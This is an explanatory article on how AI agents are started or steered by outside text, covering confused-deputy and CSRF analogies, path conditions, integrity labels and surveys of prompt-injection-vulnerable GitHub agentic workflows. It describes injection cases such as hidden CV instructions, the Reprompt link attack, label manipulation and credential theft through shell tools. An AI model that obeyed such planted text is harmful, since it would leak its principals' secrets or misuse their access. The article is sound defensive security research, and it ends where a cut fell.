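# Who Decides When an AI Agent Acts: Runs Started or Steered by Outside Text

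## How an agent run starts and who can cause it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it send mail, edit files, run commands or post comments. The model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. Many agents run only when a user types a request. Others start when an email arrives, when a stranger reports a bug in a public software project, when someone clicks a link or when a timer fires. Vendors have promoted agents that start without a typed request for over two years. Microsoft (2024) illustrated its announcement of them with an assistant that reacts to an incoming email, looks up the sender and reads the earlier correspondence.

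If an agent can start without its user, the person who causes a run may not be the person whose words tell the model what to do. Either person may have no right to direct the agent.

### Agents, tools, runs and principals

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user and relies on external tools to do so. A tool is a function that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as one that adds a label to a bug report. To use a tool, the model only writes out the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software, which is ordinary program code that engineers call the harness, then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

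A run is one period of agent activity, from the event that starts it to the agent's last action. The event that starts it is the trigger. Grida's *Triggers*, a design specification from a software project, reserves that word for any origin of work other than a person's input, because something other than the user is then asserting that work should happen. The broader definition, which also counts a typed request as a trigger, makes the cases easier to compare. An agent's trigger surface is all the events that can start it and the parties able to cause each one.

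A principal is a party whose instructions the agent should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists as principals Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. An outsider can supply text or events but has no authority to instruct the agent. Most outsiders, such as a customer who writes to a support address or a stranger who reports a bug, mean no harm.

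Many of the examples come from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, because much of the work there is public. Maintainers control a project's repository, which holds its code and the discussion about it. In a public repository, almost anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code (a pull request). GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can run a series of steps when any of this happens. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from Johns Hopkins University, calls such a series an agentic workflow if it invokes an agent.

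### Why instructions and outside content arrive together

Before each step of a run, the harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request if there is one, and whatever the agent has to work on, such as the body of an email, a web page, or the output of the last tool. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that there is only the next token inside the model, with no "data" or "instructions".

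Older systems solved a similar problem by separating commands from data. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that the telephone network once carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The phone companies ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Similarly, a programmer can write a database query so that the engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can label outside text, train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or screen the text for suspicious content. David C expects such measures to lower the odds of an attack, but doubts they will ever eliminate the risk, because each tries to impose a distinction between instructions and outside text on a technology that lacks one.

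His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in content it reads as if a principal had given them. In direct prompt injection, a user types the hostile instructions into the system.

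### Kinds of trigger

Products now offer at least seven ways to start a run.

- A typed request. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test.
- A mention in a comment. GitHub's *Triggers*, part of the documentation for its agentic workflows, describes a code-review agent that starts when a comment on a pull request opens with a set command. The command counts only as the first word, which, according to GitHub's *Command Triggers*, prevents accidental starts when people merely talk about it.
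- An incoming message. A training module, Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, has students build an agent that starts when new mail reaches a monitored Outlook inbox.
- A repository event. Anthropic, in its documentation for scheduled tasks in the coding agent Claude Code, describes a task that reviews each pull request as soon as someone opens it.
- A webhook, which is a web address that starts a job when another program calls it. A monitoring system can call one when errors pass a threshold and send the text of the alert along, and the agent then investigates and drafts a fix.
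- A link that carries a ready-made prompt. A "Summarize with AI" button on a web page opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in.
- A timer. A GitHub workflow can write a status report on a repository once a day.

One agent may have several of these triggers at once. Anthropic's documentation describes a review task that runs nightly, starts when a deployment script calls it, and also reacts to every new pull request. Finding out who can start that agent requires checking all three, because the least restricted one sets the limit on who can. GitHub also lets one workflow start when another finishes, so whoever started the earlier workflow may have caused the agent's run. GitHub's compiler adds a check that the earlier run came from the same repository and not from a fork, a copy of the project that may belong to someone else.

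A user who clicks a ready-made link starts the run but writes none of the prompt. Varonis' *Reprompt*, a security company's report on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, found that Copilot processed a prompt in a link exactly as if the user had typed it and pressed enter. Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026 and that no evidence of criminal use had appeared. Businesses have also used such links. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real businesses, that tried to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often the method works, and Microsoft reports that its effect varied between assistants and over time.

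### Who starts the run, and whose text steers it

When someone types a request, that person decides both whether the run starts and what it is for. With most other triggers, different parties make those two decisions, and product designers have handled this in different ways.

In Anthropic's scheduled tasks, the owner writes a prompt in advance, and each run receives that saved prompt as its assignment. The trigger firing shows only that an authorised session saved the prompt earlier, and it does not count as the owner's approval of anything the agent does during the run. A program that calls the webhook may also send its own text. Because anyone who holds the task's secret token can do this, the harness wraps the text in a block labelled untrusted, with a notice that Claude should follow no instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows it.

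Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, mixes instructions and event data more freely. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes a single message, the payload, that can hold both the details of an event and the author's instructions for handling them. For a new or changed database row, the default payload includes an instruction to use the row's content. An author who keeps that default and lets outsiders fill in rows puts their text right beside the instruction. Anthropic's label is more careful, but it is still a request to the model, and the labelled text ends up in the same stream of tokens as everything else.

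Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| Who starts the run | Whose content it works on | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Principal | A maintainer asks an agent to tidy notes that she wrote | Ordinary error: a vague request, a misreading, more access than the task needs |
| Principal | Outsider | A user asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's email | The stranger's text redirects a run that the user authorised for another purpose |
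| Outsider | Principal | Each new issue makes an agent rebuild a report from the maintainers' own files, without reading the issue | The outsider cannot set the task but controls when and how often it runs, and the owner pays |
| Outsider | Outsider | A stranger's email starts an agent that reads that email and replies | The outsider chooses the moment and the content, and can try again after each failure |

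Real runs usually mix these sources. An agent that reads a stranger's email also has its owner's standing instructions, and an agent that began with its owner's files may fetch a web page halfway through. The table puts a run in an outsider row once any outsider's text reaches the model. A timer belongs with the principals because the owner set it, although nobody may be watching when it fires. If an action would normally need someone's approval and nobody is present to give it, Grida's specification requires the system to refuse the action or report that it needs an answer.

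The possible harm depends on what the agent can reach, and an agent usually works with somebody else's access. In Copilot Studio, event triggers run on the credentials of the person who built the agent. In Claude Code, commits and messages from a scheduled task appear under the owner's name. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes how, in repositories, outside text can influence the agent's use of tools under the workflow's authority. David C likens the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party gets to act on its behalf. The Frontier Model Forum repeats the "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb, that the danger to private data rises sharply when one agent can access the data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. An email agent that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and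 sends mail can do all three.

### Direct and indirect triggering

Fendley and colleagues name the two table rows in which an outsider's content reaches the agent. Their attacker is an external user without privileges. On GitHub, this means someone who is not a maintainer, collaborator or member of the organisation. On n8n, a service for automating business tasks, it means someone outside the workspace who cannot run, edit or approve workflows. This attacker can still do what any member of the public can, such as open an issue, fill in a form or send an email.

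In direct triggering, an ordinary action of this kind starts the workflow and supplies the content that the agent processes. In indirect triggering, an authorised user starts the workflow after reviewing or responding to the outsider's content, which the agent then processes. Because these definitions come from a study of hijacking, they do not cover an outsider who starts a run without steering it. They also fit scheduled runs poorly. An agent that reads the day's new issues at midnight runs on its owner's authority, as in indirect triggering, but no authorised person has looked at the issues first.

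Indirect triggering prevents an outsider from controlling when the agent runs, but its protection depends on the reviewer and the agent reading the same thing. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. A page may not display everything the agent receives, and an outsider may change the text after the authorised person has approved it. GitHub has a setting that locks an issue against changes while a workflow runs, but it does not lock pull requests.

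A mention in a comment can trigger an agent directly or indirectly. The command is only text, and anyone who can comment can write it. A caller check makes the triggering indirect, because ordinary code tests whether that commenter may start the agent before the run begins.

### An invented example: labelling new issues

Suppose the maintainers of a small public project receive more bug reports than they can sort. They set up an agent to read each new issue and attach one label from a fixed list: bug, question, feature request, or urgent. GitHub describes this kind of sorting as a standard use of its agentic workflows. The maintainers write the standing instruction and give the agent two tools, one that reads an issue and one that adds a label.

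At first, the maintainers let anyone's issue start the agent, which is called direct triggering. When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub registers the event and starts the workflow, and the harness combines the maintainers' instruction with the issue's title and description. The model names a label and the code attaches it. If the stranger's text persuades the model to label a trivial complaint "urgent", the maintainers lose only a few minutes, because the agent can do so little. But labels can also trigger workflows. If another workflow starts on "urgent" and accepts labels from agents, the stranger has started that workflow too.

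After some nuisance reports, the maintainers change the rule so that the agent starts only when a maintainer mentions it in a comment. A caller check rejects mentions from anyone else. Strangers can no longer control how many runs happen or when. But the model still reads the same issue, so a sentence that misled it before can mislead it again if a maintainer calls the agent on that issue, as maintainers do when an issue looks normal. The project also loses much of the convenience, because someone now has to open every report before the agent can sort it. An approval gate, which GitHub also supports, has much the same drawback, because the run waits until a reviewer approves it.

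The maintainers then give the agent a tool for running shell commands so that it can try to reproduce each bug before choosing a label. Its task is still labelling, but a run that goes wrong can now do whatever the commands allow, which may include reading files, finding passwords or access keys on the machine, and sending them elsewhere. Fendley and colleagues call a workflow hijackable when an attacker's text enters the prompt, sensitive credentials are accessible at run time, and the agent has the capabilities to obtain and disclose them. The labelling agent already met the first condition, and the shell tool can supply the other two.

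The start rule still affects how easily a stranger can trigger a run. If anyone's issue starts the agent, a stranger needs only an account and can keep trying, whereas a rule that only maintainers can start it forces the stranger to wait for one. Neither version limits what the commands can do once the run has gone wrong, which is why Fendley and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's credentials, tools and outputs as well as who may invoke it. GitHub's defaults also restrict the agent, giving it read-only access to the repository, allowing only the write actions that maintainers have declared, and keeping secrets outside its environment. Some projects depart from such defaults for convenience. The coding tool Cline, for example, had an issue-sorting agent with command access before its security incident in February 2026.

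### Starting runs without steering them

In the version where anyone's issue starts the agent, a stranger could open 200 blank issues, and the project would pay for 200 runs even if the agent labelled every issue correctly. GitHub lists two costs for each run, the workflow's computing time and the use of the model. Its default ceiling on model use is 1,000 credits per run at one cent each, or $10, so model use for 200 runs could cost at most $2,000 under that setting. Labelling a blank issue would cost far less than $10, but an agent that investigates each report at length might come near the ceiling.

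Other platforms charge for runs differently. Copilot Studio counts every payload from a trigger as a billable message. Microsoft warns that triggers that fire too often can push an agent past its quota, and the service may then slow the agent down. Runs of a Claude Code task draw on the owner's own usage allowance. Owners can limit these costs. GitHub lets them set a date after which a workflow stops responding to its triggers, and Grida's specification requires a rate limit on every external source.

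Such limits protect the budget but can also block legitimate runs. Anthropic caps the number of GitHub events that can start runs each hour and drops any beyond the cap until the hour resets. A stranger who fills the quota with blank issues or empty pull requests therefore prevents genuine ones from starting runs for the rest of that hour. The cap applies to the whole account as well as to each task, so a flood of events in one repository could also prevent the owner's agents from starting in others.

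## Theory: borrowed authority and the origin of instructions

The labelling agent uses the maintainers' access while it works on a stranger's text. Programs in this position caused problems long before language models existed. Two older cases, a compiler that overwrote a billing file and browsers that send forged requests, help show which protections can also be used for agents.

### The confused deputy

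Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics for the programming language in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

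Hardy can't find a faulty piece of code. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse all such writes. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to add each new one to the list of refused names. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on.

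Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also protected things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and permit their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write its output there.

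The user in this story had every right to run the compiler, so a caller check would have let the request through.

Capabilities work here because the user had to name the file. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, shows that capabilities don't prevent every confused-deputy attack. It defines a program as free of such attacks if, for every memory location an attacker might want to change, the attacker either cannot affect the value that ends up there or could have written that value directly. It then gives small programs that fail this test even with capabilities. One copies a value from a location the attacker may write to into a protected location, which the attacker may not write to. Another reads a true-or-false value that the attacker has set and writes 41 or 42 to a protected location accordingly. The attacker never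 names the protected location, so there is no capability to withhold.

An agent is closer to these programs than to Hardy's compiler. It already has its tools, and the stranger's text affects which ones it uses and what it writes with them.

### Forged requests in the browser

A web browser also acts for more than one party. It sends requests for its user, with the user's login, and it carries out instructions in the pages the user visits. In *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, a post to a security mailing list, Sitaker (2000) identified this as a confused-deputy problem. Waterken, a web software project, directly compares the browser to Hardy's compiler, because the browser cannot specify whether a request was made at the user's direction or came only from a page the user opened.

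MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, uses a bank to illustrate the resulting attack. A customer signs in, and the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back with later requests so that the bank can recognise the session. The customer then visits a malicious page containing a hidden copy of the bank's transfer form, with the attacker as the recipient, and a script that submits the form as soon as the page loads. If the browser attaches the cookie, as it would for any other request to the bank, the bank transfers the money. The attack works only if the site changes something in response to a request, recognises the user by cookies alone, and asks only for details that an attacker can predict.

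One defence is to check where the request came from. Current browsers add a header that shows whether a request came from the server's own site or another, and the server can refuse requests from other sites. In 2008 the nearest equivalent was the Referer header, which gives the address of the page that made the request, but many networks removed it for privacy. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, measured how often this happened by placing advertisements that made 283,945 browsers contact their servers. The header was often missing on unencrypted connections but rarely on encrypted ones, where a site that required it would have worked for 99.9% of the users they observed. They also proposed a new header, Origin, which would identify the site without revealing the page.

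The other common defence is a secret token. The bank includes an unpredictable value in its real transfer form and accepts a transfer only if the request contains that value. The attacker's page can copy the form but can't guess the token. On a web-standards mailing list, Barth quotes a correspondent who favours tokens for much the same reason that Hardy favoured capabilities, which is that the request itself carries the authority to act.

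Neither defence helps if the attacker can get a script into the bank's own pages. The request then comes from the right site, and the script can read the token. Barth and colleagues leave script injection out of their study and note that a secure site needs separate protection against it.

### Authentic requests and hostile text

Some agent triggers have the same weakness as the bank's form. A ready-made link, like the ones Varonis studied, opens an assistant under the user's login with a prompt someone else wrote. The assistant's developer can use the web's remedy and check that the request came from the assistant's own page, or wait for the user to confirm the prompt. A webhook can require a secret token from the program that calls it. In each case, ordinary code authenticates the request by establishing who made it before the model reads anything.

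This is harder for triggers meant to accept input from strangers. Barth and colleagues found that developers often forgot to protect login forms, because before login there is no session to tie a token to. A new customer's first email has no earlier session either, but a support agent still has to accept it. The owner could verify that the customer sent the message, but that wouldn't settle whether its text should determine which tools the agent uses.

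Authentication alone does not protect an agent from indirect triggering. A maintainer's request to label an issue would pass an origin check, a token check and a caller check, and the agent would still read what a stranger wrote in the issue. In web security terms, this is closer to script injection than to request forgery, because the hostile content is inside a session that the right person opened.

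### The path condition

An event usually has to pass several tests, called guards, before it reaches the agent. A workflow's settings might require a certain kind of event, and a later script might check the first word of a comment. Fendley and colleagues combine all the guards along one route from event to agent into a single formula, called the path condition.

Let x stand for the fields that an outsider controls, such as the text of a comment, and r for everything the outsider cannot set, such as the list of people with write access. If the guards on a route are g₁ to gₙ, an outsider can start the run by that route when some choice of x makes this true, with r as it actually stands:

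g₁(x, r) ∧ g₂(x, r) ∧ … ∧ gₙ(x, r)

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the agent has several routes, one that an outsider can satisfy is enough.

Fendley and colleagues automate the calculation and use it to search public workflows. Their tool treats the outsider's fields as unknowns, but not credentials, repository settings or maintainers' approvals. It follows each route, collects the guards into a formula, and passes the formula to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy every guard or establishes that none exist. The tool classifies a route as unknown if a guard depends on code it can't translate.

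The labelling agent is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a comment starts it, and consider three guards:

- E: somebody has posted a new comment on an issue.
- P: the comment begins with "@agent".
- W: the commenter has write access to the repository.

A stranger controls the comment's text and which of their own accounts posts it, but cannot give any of those accounts write access.

With the prefix guard alone, the path condition is E ∧ P. The stranger can make both parts true and start the agent by posting a comment that begins with "@agent", so the prefix does not restrict who can start it.

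When the maintainers add "and author has write access", the condition becomes E ∧ P ∧ W. W is false for every account the stranger holds, so the condition is false no matter how the stranger words the comment.

| Path condition | A stranger comments "@agent" | A maintainer comments "@agent" | Can an outsider start the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E ∧ P | true ∧ true = true | true ∧ true = true | Yes |
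| E ∧ P ∧ W | true ∧ true ∧ false = false | true ∧ true ∧ true = true | No |

Real projects have used weaker conditions than either. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* gives a simplified version of an issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's public Codex repository. Its path condition amounts to somebody having opened an issue, since that event starts the workflow and the setting for permitted users is an asterisk, which admits everybody.

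The answer depends on sorting the fields correctly into x and r. The second workflow starts on the label "urgent". Strangers can't attach labels themselves, so an analyst might put the label in r, but a stranger's text can influence the agent that attaches it. Fendley and colleagues' method follows values that one step writes and a later guard tests, but no solver can predict which label a language model will choose, so a cautious analyst would treat the label as outsider-controlled. A bot with write access that starts its comments by repeating strangers' words raises the same difficulty, because W is true of the bot.

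### Integrity labels

The path condition covers only the start of a run. The most useful idea for what happens afterwards comes from the data integrity models that Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s for military computers. These models label each program and each piece of data by how much the system trusts it. In one of them, the low-water mark model, a program that reads less trusted data takes on that data's lower label, and from then on it may change only things labeled no higher than that.

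For an agent, the rule is that a run is only as trusted as the least trusted text that can influence its actions:

trust(run) = the minimum of trust(t), over every text t that can influence the run's actions

In this example, text from maintainers has a trust of 2 and text from strangers has a trust of 0. In the version where any issue starts the agent, the prompt contains the maintainers' standing instruction and the stranger's issue, so the run's trust is min(2, 0) = 0. In the version with the write-access guard, the prompt also contains a maintainer's comment, but the run's trust is still min(2, 2, 0) = 0. The guard changes the answer to the path condition but not the run's trust.

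Biba's original rule covers everything a program reads, while the version above covers only text that can influence actions. The difference matters little inside a language model, since any part of the prompt may affect the next token. It matters when ordinary code keeps a text out of the prompt or restricts what the model's answer can do.

Biba also described two alternatives. The strict integrity model forbids a program to read anything less trusted than itself, so the labelling agent could not read strangers' issues. The ring model lets a program read anything and keep its label. According to slides for a Purdue University security course, the ring model assumes that a program can process its inputs correctly, while the low-water mark model allows for contamination by what the program reads. An agent that keeps its owner's full access whatever it reads is following the ring model, which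 is reasonable only if a language model can be relied on to handle hostile text.

### The comparison with SQL injection

David C argued in his December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can. He was disputing a common view among web developers that prompt injection is a new form of SQL injection. In an SQL injection, a visitor types text into a web form, the site pastes it into a database command, and the database executes part of the visitor's text. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the text apart.

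David C regards prompt injection as a different kind of problem from SQL injection because a language model has no separation between instructions and data to enforce. A developer who assumes otherwise will expect a fix like the parameterised query and may rely on a product that claims to be one. He gives the same warning when he compares the model to a confused deputy and calls it "inherently confusable".

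He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model. He also recommends a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. This is Biba's low-water mark applied to permissions. An agent that has read a stranger's email would keep only the tools that its owner would let a stranger use.

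The argument is strong because it rests on how models work, not on a list of successful attacks, so better training could make such attacks rarer without refuting it. For the same reason, an owner can't use it to estimate how often a particular agent will fail. David C also writes at one point that the risk can't be mitigated, but elsewhere says only that there is "a good chance" it never will be in the way SQL injection was.

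He contrasts language models with classical confused deputies, which he says developers can fix. He may be too optimistic about fixing older software, because Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities fail to prevent some attacks even in a very small programming language. The method that prevented all of them without restricting the programs was full provenance tracking, which labels every value with the least trusted source that affected it, including sources that affected only which branch the program took. An agent's choice of its next step is such a branch. Once a stranger's issue is in the prompt, full tracking would mark everything the model writes, including its choice of tools, as influenced by the stranger.

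### Control of the trigger, ownership and safety

A principal that controls a trigger doesn't necessarily own it, because ownership requires deciding both whether a run starts and what it is for. The write-access guard gives the maintainers only the first decision. No stranger can satisfy the path condition, but the run's trust is still 0, and the stranger's issue may still determine what the agent does.

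The path condition is not always necessary for safety either. Suppose the owner sets a minimum trust for each action, perhaps 0 for adding a label and 2 for running a command, and counts the agent as safe if every action meets its minimum. This test does not use the path condition. Any stranger can start the agent that rebuilds a report whenever a new issue arrives, but only the maintainers' instruction and files influence it, so its trust is min(2, 2) = 2, which meets the minimum for running a command.

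The stranger still decides when the run happens. Rajani and colleagues' full tracking would record this influence. In addition to the labels on values, it keeps a label for whatever influenced whether the program reached its current command. In a run that a stranger started, this label is low from the beginning. For the report, the stranger's control over timing matters little beyond the cost of extra runs and the limits they use up. But if the same event made an agent publish the maintainers' latest code to their customers, a stranger could release a half-finished version by opening a blank issue. An owner can leave a trigger open to outsiders only if their text cannot choose the actions and those actions are acceptable at any time and in any number.

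### How much influence to allow

One objection is that agents have to let outside content influence them to be useful, so an owner can't keep all low-trust text away from the model. A labelling agent can't label an issue it ignores, and a support agent's answer has to depend on the customer's question. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of code review, where the agent's task is to examine an untrusted contribution.

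But an owner can choose which decisions the text influences. Hardy's compiler already required a similar distinction. In Rajani and colleagues' version, the compiler charges for its use. A caller may legitimately affect the bill by submitting a longer program, but must not be able to write whatever they like in the billing file. The paper lets a programmer mark part of a program as endorsed, which means the programmer deliberately accepts the caller's influence on it. The step that computes the bill is endorsed because it writes only what a billing function returns. The step that writes the compiled program to a file the caller chooses is not endorsed and still fails the test.

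The same division suits the labelling agent. The model has no tools and returns only the name of a label. Ordinary code checks the name against the four permitted labels and, if it matches, attaches it to that issue. A stranger may still get a trivial complaint marked "urgent", but can't get a command run, however persuasive the text. The check is essential, because separating the two steps achieves little if the second accepts anything. In the simplified Codex workflow, which lacks this check, one job gets labels from the model and another attaches whatever labels the first returns.

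Such a line is harder to draw when the work is open-ended. If an agent repairs a bug that a stranger has described, the description has to affect the code, and nobody can list the acceptable programs in advance. UT Austin's slides instead restrict the agent's access, by running it where it can read no secrets or has no network access. They also sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. A developer can inspect and reverse an edit to a file, so the agent may make edits freely, but nobody can take back a password that has left the machine. Uploads and deployments should wait for a person's approval. That approval is also an endorsement, and its value depends on how carefully the person reviews the action. The slides warn that permission prompts fail when people grow tired of them.

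Research designs such as CaMeL and FIDES aim to enforce limits of this kind in code outside the model. Even if enforcement were perfect, somebody would still have to decide what the limits are, and for some tasks no good choice exists. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoices in her inbox. The amount and the account number have to come from the outsider's text, and she may not be able to get the money back. She can let the assistant pay suppliers whose account details she has already confirmed, but somebody has to check a new supplier's details by hand, which is much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

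## Surveys of workflows that outsiders can start

Public repositories contain thousands of agentic workflows, far too many to analyse by hand as the labelling agent was. In May 2026 two research groups published tools that automate the analysis. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, by Shenao Wang, Xinyi Hou and colleagues, presents a tool that searches for workflows where a stranger's text can reach a language model without an effective check on who started the run. The tool by Fendley and colleagues searches for workflows where an attacker can make the agent misuse its access, usually by disclosing a password or key.

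Each study found a problem in about 3.7% of the GitHub workflows it examined. The two percentages match by coincidence, because they are shares of different things.

### Caller checks in published actions

Many GitHub workflows call actions, which are reusable components that other people have published. An action that runs an agent can include a check on the caller's identity, which saves each workflow's author from writing one. Wang and colleagues collected 1,035 actions, nearly all from the AI section of GitHub's marketplace, and analysed the settings of 1,033. Only 21 of those (2%) offered such a check.

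That count is rough. The researchers had a language model extract each action's settings from its files and told it to leave a field empty if the evidence was uncertain, so it may have missed some checks. Two researchers reviewed 100 records by hand and disagreed with the model on about 4% of the fields, which is large compared with a result of 2%. The count also includes 301 actions that don't use a language model. Among the 732 that do, still at most 3% have a caller check.

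Anthropic's action for Claude Code appears in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows that Wang and colleagues collected, and OpenAI's action for Codex appears in 492. Both offer a caller check, so up to 43% of the workflows could use one. Workflow authors can also open either check to everybody, as in the Codex labelling workflow. The other eight actions that appear in at least 100 workflows offer no caller check, so workflow authors who use them have to write their own.

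### Sources, sinks and guards

Wang and colleagues' tool, TaintAWI, reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint tracking, which marks data an outsider controls and follows it to places where it could do harm.

The tool uses lists of sources, sinks and guards. Sources are fields that an outsider can fill in, such as an issue's title, a comment's text or the branch name in a proposed change. Sinks are places where this text could have an effect, such as an agent's prompt or a command that edits an issue. Guards may be an action's list of permitted users, a check of the author's role in the project, or a rule that a maintainer must first apply a label. The tool ignores any guard that is set to allow everyone.

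TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph that shows where data can flow, for example from an issue's title into a prompt, or from one job's output into the next job. It then marks everything that data from a source can reach. Older tools stop tracing at the model, because the model's answer is not a copy of its prompt. TaintAWI treats the whole answer as influenced by an outsider if any part of the prompt was, the same cautious assumption as in Biba's low-water mark. Last, the tool checks the guards and drops every path that an outsider cannot follow.

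The remaining paths follow two patterns. In the first, called prompt-to-agent, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent can act on it directly. In the second, called prompt-to-script, outside text reaches a model, and a later script uses the model's answer. The model may have no tools, because the script carries out the actions.

Google's official example for sorting issues with its Gemini action had a prompt-to-script path. A scheduled workflow gave the model a batch of issues, and the model returned issue numbers with the labels to attach. A script checked that the labels were permitted but not that the numbers belonged to the batch, so a stranger's issue could get another issue relabelled. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, but the researchers estimate that more than 100 other workflows had adopted it or a close variant.

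### Why a written warning does not count

Some workflow authors tell the model in the prompt to ignore injection attempts. TaintAWI does not treat this warning as a guard. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model interprets both the warning and the attack.

A warning may still make attacks fail more often, so under this rule TaintAWI can count workflows that would resist most attempts. But the rule is reasonable for a survey of what an outsider could do. Fendley and colleagues list nine notable examples of the GitHub workflows they found vulnerable, and six had safeguards in the prompt. These examples show that such safeguards can fail, but not how often, because the nine were selected.

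Few workflow authors write these warnings. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, studied 1,248 files in GitHub's own format for agentic workflows, which combines an agent's instructions and settings in one document. They labelled the instructions in a sample of nearly 300 and found that 9.4% addressed prompt injection. They did not label the settings, so a file without a warning may still restrict who can call the agent or what it is permitted to do.

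### What TaintAWI found

Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for workflows that call any of the actions they had collected, and found 13,392 in 10,792 repositories. In 881 of the workflows, outside text had a path to a sink. An effective guard blocked that path in 362, leaving 519 for the tool to report. The guard was usually the action's own caller check, and only 56 workflows had one written into the workflow itself.

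The researchers then reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable and 23 false alarms. "Confirmed" therefore means that a person examined the workflow and agreed that an outsider could reach the sink under the study's assumptions. Wang and colleagues do not report attacking these workflows, and they acknowledge that a repository's policies, a missing secret or a workflow that fails to run could prevent an attack in practice.

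Other people had already reported 153 of the 496, but nobody had fixed them. The other 343 were new. The researchers prioritized 187 whose repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. The remaining 156 had neither, so some are probably abandoned experiments. Of the 187, 102 had no private channel for security reports, and the researchers sent full reports on the other 85. They received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. This is good evidence that those 24 were real problems, but most of the 343 still have no independent assessment.

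The confirmed cases are spread unevenly across the actions. Each share below is the number of confirmed cases for an action divided by the number of workflows that call it.

| Action | Workflows that call it | Confirmed cases | Share | Offers a caller check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
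| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions with caller checks have the lowest shares. The check probably helps, but people also use these actions for different jobs. An action from TestDriver, a software-testing company, has no caller check and appears in 300 workflows, but it accounts for at most 13 confirmed cases.

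GitHub's ai-inference sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, without giving the model tools. It accounts for 79% of the confirmed cases, so most of them do not involve an agent in the sense used here. Prompt-to-script paths occur in 419 cases and prompt-to-agent paths in 103; 26 cases have both. Part of ai-inference's share comes from one GitHub template that summarised every new issue. The template pasted the model's summary straight into a shell command, where part of the summary could run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 reported workflows still used the old version.

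What an outsider could achieve also varied. In 391 cases the path led to a change on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 307 it led to a shell command or another tool. The researchers recorded a direct network connection in only four cases, although a shell command can often make one too.

TaintAWI also missed some cases. The researchers ran four other scanners on the same workflows and examined 400 alerts that only those scanners had raised, of which 13 were real. Since the scanners raised thousands of alerts, TaintAWI probably missed at least dozens of vulnerable workflows.

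### Finding a route from event to agent

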